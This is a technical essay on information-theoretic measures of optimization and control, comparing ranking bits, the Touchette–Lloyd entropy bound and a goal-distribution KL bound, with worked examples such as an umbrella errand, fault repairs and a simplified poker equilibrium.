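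Another commenter objected that optimization may involve hardly any compression. Suppose a world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and someone dislikes a randomly chosen quarter of them and likes all the others equally. Specifying one of the liked states takes 99.58 bits instead of 100, so satisfying this person shortens the description by only 0.42 bits, however much is at stake. Wentworth considered this a strength of the measure, because a target that fills three quarters of the possibilities is easy to hit. Ranking bits also give 0.42, but cross-entropy does not. If liked states have a utility of 1 and disliked ones 0, moving from a random state to a liked one saves α/4 bits, which can be any positive number. So cross-entropy shows which of two policies is better, but the size of the difference in bits depends partly on convention.

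### Why the obvious theorem fails

*Proof Explained* lists a version of the control theorem for expected utility as a subject for further work. The natural attempt replaces entropy with cross-entropy and keeps the rest, including a maximum over all initial distributions. The resulting inequality is true, but the information term is unnecessary because no sighted policy can gain more than the best blind policy gains from its best initial distribution.

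This happens because a policy's expected gain in utility is the average of the gains from each state-action pair, so some pair gains at least as much as the policy does. A blind policy that always takes that action, starting from a distribution in which that state is certain, achieves that pair's gain. With the password-guarded display, the blind policy always enters the same password, and its gain is greatest when that password is certain to be right. Entropy behaves differently because a mixture of distributions can be more uncertain than any of its parts.

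Touchette and Lloyd's proof does generalize in another direction. For any reference distribution r, it limits how far a policy can move the system away from r:

D(p_Y‖r) − D(p_X‖r) ≤ B_r + I(X;A)

Here p_X and p_Y are the initial and final distributions, and B_r is the largest such increase that a blind policy can achieve from any initial distribution. If r is uniform, this is the original theorem. But an owner usually wants the system to move toward a distribution rather than away from one.

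### The loss and the blurred policy

A theorem of August 2026 covers movement toward a goal by comparing policies that start from the same initial distribution. As before, let p be the outcome distribution of a sighted policy and q that of its blind counterpart. Their losses are

L = D(g‖p) and L₀ = D(g‖q)

The goal g is the first argument of the divergence here, whereas Wentworth's decomposition puts it second. If the owner wants a switch always on and a device leaves it on 99 percent of the time, D(g‖p) is −log 0.99 = 0.0145 bits, but D(p‖g) is infinite because the device sometimes does what the goal rules out. Putting the goal first therefore gives a nearly successful policy a small loss. However, the loss is infinite if g gives positive probability to an outcome that the policy never produces. In the example with three utilities, always achieving the best outcome has infinite loss, so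 this theorem isn't the missing theorem about expected utility. The two do coincide when the goal is a single outcome, and the loss is then −log of the probability of achieving it.

With everything in nats and L finite, one version of the theorem with explicit constants is

L₀ − L ≤ I(X;A) + 2√(L · I(X;A)) + M√(L/2)

where M = ln(1/p_min) and p_min is the probability of the least likely initial state that can occur. The left side is how much closer the policy comes to the goal because it can see. Without the two square roots, the inequality would look just like Touchette and Lloyd's.

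The proof starts from an exact equation:

L₀ − L = D(p‖q) + Σ [g(y) − p(y)] ln[p(y)/q(y)]

D(p‖q) is at most I(X;A) by the data processing inequality. The sum is the correction, and only two kinds of outcome can make it positive.

Some outcomes are more frequent under g than under p, and more frequent under p than under q. In every state, the blind counterpart takes each action with at least p_min times the sighted policy's probability, so q(y) is at least p_min · p(y), and the logarithm for these outcomes is at most M. Pinsker's inequality bounds the sum of their differences g(y) − p(y) by √(L/2), so together they contribute at most M√(L/2).

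Other outcomes are less frequent under g than under p, and less frequent under p than under q. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum over these outcomes by a product of two factors. The first factor measures how far p is from g and is at most √(2L), and the second measures how far q is from p and is at most √(2·I(X;A)). Multiplying these two limits gives the remaining term, 2√(L · I(X;A)).

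The general theorem also covers baselines that use some information about the initial state. Let V be part of that state, or a summary of it. The blurred policy depends only on V, and for each value of V it takes each action as often as the original policy does on average among states with that value. If V reveals nothing about the state, the blurred policy is the blind counterpart. Otherwise the losses become averages over V, p_min becomes the smallest probability of a state given V, and I(X;A) becomes I(X;A|V), the information the action gives about the state beyond what V gives. If V is a barometer reading, for example, the theorem limits how much a forecaster can gain from information that isn't in the reading.

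### Why the correction has to stay

The keep-or-flip switch shows that a controller's information alone does not limit how much it can reduce its loss. With a fair switch and a sensor that is wrong 10 percent of the time, the controller has 0.53 bits of information. If the owner wants the switch on, the controller's loss is −log 0.9 = 0.15 bits, compared with 1 bit for a controller without the sensor. The sensor therefore reduces the loss by 0.85 bits, which is more than the information it provides.

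Replacing the square roots with a fixed multiple of L would not help either. Suppose the same controller leaves the switch on 90 percent of the time, but the owner wants it on 95 percent of the time. The loss is 0.024 bits, and the reduction exceeds the information by 0.16 bits. If the owner wants 91 percent, the loss falls to 0.0008 bits, about a 29th as much, but the excess falls only to 0.032 bits, a fifth as much. As the goal gets closer to what the controller does, the excess shrinks roughly as the square root of the loss, so it becomes larger relative to the loss.

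If the policy achieves the goal exactly, L is zero and both corrections vanish:

L₀ ≤ I(X;A)

When the goal is a single best outcome, this bound is the earlier limit on ranking bits against the blind counterpart, but it also applies to goals spread over many outcomes. It implies that if I bits are enough to achieve a goal exactly, some blind policy has a loss of at most I bits.

The M term can make the bound useless when some initial states are very rare. If a policy succeeds 99 percent of the time and a single state has a probability of one in a million, the term can reach 1.4 bits. A bound that starts from a blind loss of 1 bit is then vacuous.

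### Finding the best blind policy

An observer who doesn't know how often the policy takes each action can't calculate L₀. But L₀ is at least L*, the smallest loss of any blind policy, and the inequality remains true if L* replaces L₀. Because L* depends only on the goal, the initial distribution and the dynamics, the new inequality gives a lower bound on the information that any policy needs to achieve a given loss.

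The substitution can weaken the conclusion. The device that senses and flips a switch could instead have achieved the goal by forcing the switch on without sensing it, so L* is zero and an observer can certify nothing from it. The device's blind counterpart flips the switch at random and has a loss of 1 bit, so an observer who knows that the device never forces the switch can certify the full bit.

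An algorithm finds L* for any goal whose outcomes are all possible, in the sense that each outcome with positive probability under g can result from some action. Let p(y|a) be the chance of outcome y when a blind policy takes action a from the given start. Begin with a policy π that takes all actions equally often, calculate its outcome distribution q, and replace π(a) with

π(a) · Σ g(y) p(y|a) / q(y)

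summed over y. Then repeat. Each update imagines that outcomes occur as often as the goal requires and asks how often each action would have been responsible for them. Those shares become the new policy. The same kind of update, known as the Richardson–Lucy algorithm, restores blurred images.

No update increases the loss. With m actions, the loss after n updates is within (log m)/(n + 1) of L*, so an observer can stop at any time and subtract this margin from the loss to get a lower bound on L*.

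Suppose a program must label pictures, half of cats and half of dogs. It can answer "cat", answer "dog" or copy an existing label that is right 90 percent of the time. The best blind policy is to always copy, which has a loss of 0.152 bits. The algorithm starts by choosing each action a third of the time, which has a loss of 0.66 bits. Each update multiplies the odds of copying over answering "cat" by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. After ten updates, the policy copies 99.4 percent of the time and its loss is 0.156 bits. This is about 0.004 bits above the minimum, well within the guaranteed margin of 0.144 bits.

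The algorithm also works when some actions are forbidden, which suggests a way to test how much information a controller has about the dynamics, as opposed to the initial state. Suppose a machine reliably solves a Rubik's cube, and someone forbids it to turn one face clockwise. Three counterclockwise turns have the same effect, so a machine with enough information about how the cube works would need at most three times as many moves. If the machine now fails nine times out of ten, it had less of this information than its earlier success suggested.

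### Two cases where failure is orderly

A person has an errand to run, and rain and dry weather are equally likely. The person can go out with an umbrella, go out without one or stay at home. The outcome Y is 1 if the person goes out suitably equipped and 0 otherwise, and the goal is for Y always to be 1. Suppose the person achieves Y = 1 in 99 percent of cases.

Entropy falls by 0.92 bits, from 1 bit to 0.08. But always staying at home makes Y certain to be 0, which reduces entropy by a full bit without any information about the weather. The blind maximum is therefore 1 bit, so Touchette and Lloyd's theorem doesn't show that the controller had any information. Narrowing the maximum to the actual start wouldn't help, because staying at home removes the full bit from there too.

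Staying at home does nothing for the goal. A blind policy is suitably equipped at most half the time, so L* is 1 bit. Solving the inequality for the information gives

I(X;A) ≥ ( √(L* − M√(L/2)) − √L )²

when the larger root exists and exceeds √L. Here L* and M are both ln 2 and L is 0.01 nats, which certifies at least 0.49 nats, or 0.71 bits. The least information that allows 99 percent success is in fact 0.92 bits, so the corrections cost about a fifth of a bit.

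A service with six equally likely fault modes and five repairs gives a similar result without corrections. The first repair fixes faults 1 and 2, the second fixes 2 and 3, and so on up to the fifth, which fixes 5 and 6. An operator always picks a repair that works, and Y records only whether the service is running again.

The operator reduces entropy from log 6 = 2.58 bits to zero. The blind maximum is 2 bits, because any fixed repair leaves the service down for the four equally likely faults it can't fix, which reduces entropy over those faults from 2 bits to zero. The entropy bound therefore shows that the operator has at least 0.58 bits of information. Any fixed repair achieves the goal a third of the time, so L* is log 3, and the bound that includes the goal shows that the operator must have at least 1.58 bits. This bound is exact, since an operator who uses only the first, third and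 fifth repairs needs to know only which of three pairs contains the fault.

In both examples, the entropy bound is weak because a blind policy can fail predictably. Including a goal in the bound removes the credit for predictable failure. In the more extreme case of the password-guarded display, the entropy bound implied nothing, but L* is 50 bits, which is exactly how much the controller has to know.

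### A goal that is itself random

In poker, a player with a pair of nines raises, one opponent raises again, and everyone else folds. Under the game-theoretically optimal strategy, the Nash equilibrium, the player sometimes folds this hand, sometimes calls and sometimes raises. If the player always did the same thing, the opponent could predict it and take advantage.

No ranking of the three actions can express how often to take each one. If one action ranks highest, the best policy is to take it every time. If all three rank equally, always folding is as good as any mixture. Maximizing expected utility doesn't determine the frequencies either, because against an opponent who also plays the equilibrium, all the actions that a player mixes have the same expected payoff. A goal distribution specifies the frequencies directly.

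In a simplified game, a player has a strong or weak hand with equal probability and can raise or call. Suppose the equilibrium is to raise three quarters of the time with a strong hand and one quarter of the time with a weak one. Let Y record both the hand and the action, so that the goal includes the relationship between them. A player who can't see the hand does best by raising half the time, which gives L* = 0.19 bits. A player who follows the equilibrium exactly has zero loss and so needs at least 0.19 bits of information about the hand, which is also how much the equilibrium uses.

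The entropy bound doesn't reflect this. The hand has 1 bit of entropy, and the hand and action together have 1.81 bits, so playing well adds 0.81 bits, while always raising would add none. The choice of Y also matters. If Y recorded only the action, the goal would be to raise half the time, and a player could achieve that by tossing a coin without looking at the cards.

### What each measure requires

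| | Ranking bits | Entropy bound | Goal-distribution bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the goal | An ordering of outcomes | None | A probability for every outcome |
| Basis of comparison | A baseline distribution | The effect of every action from every possible start | The initial distribution and the effect of every action from it |
| Record of the policy | One outcome | The entropies of X and Y | The loss L |
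| What it certifies | How rarely the baseline does as well | A minimum of information about the initial state | A minimum of information about the initial state |

Of the three, ranking bits require the least data, and only they apply to a single run. They certify information only when the baseline is the blind counterpart and the policy guarantees the score. The goal-distribution bound requires the most from the owner, but in one respect it requires less from the observer than the entropy bound does, because it doesn't involve starts that don't occur. The result by Harwood and colleagues about transition rules doesn't require the observer to know the goal, but it applies only to optimal policies.

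The observer can put any distribution into the goal-distribution bound, whether or not the owner or the controller has that goal. The controller with crossed wires always leaves the switch off. If the observer uses "on" as the goal, the loss is infinite and the bound certifies nothing. If the observer uses "off", the loss is zero and the bound certifies 1 bit.

An observer who knows the whole outcome distribution can use it as the goal. The loss is then zero by definition, the corrections vanish, and the information must be at least the smallest KL divergence of the policy's outcomes from those of any blind policy. For the person with the umbrella, this raises the certified amount from 0.71 bits to the full 0.92. The observer still needs the owner's actual goal to judge whether the person used the information well.
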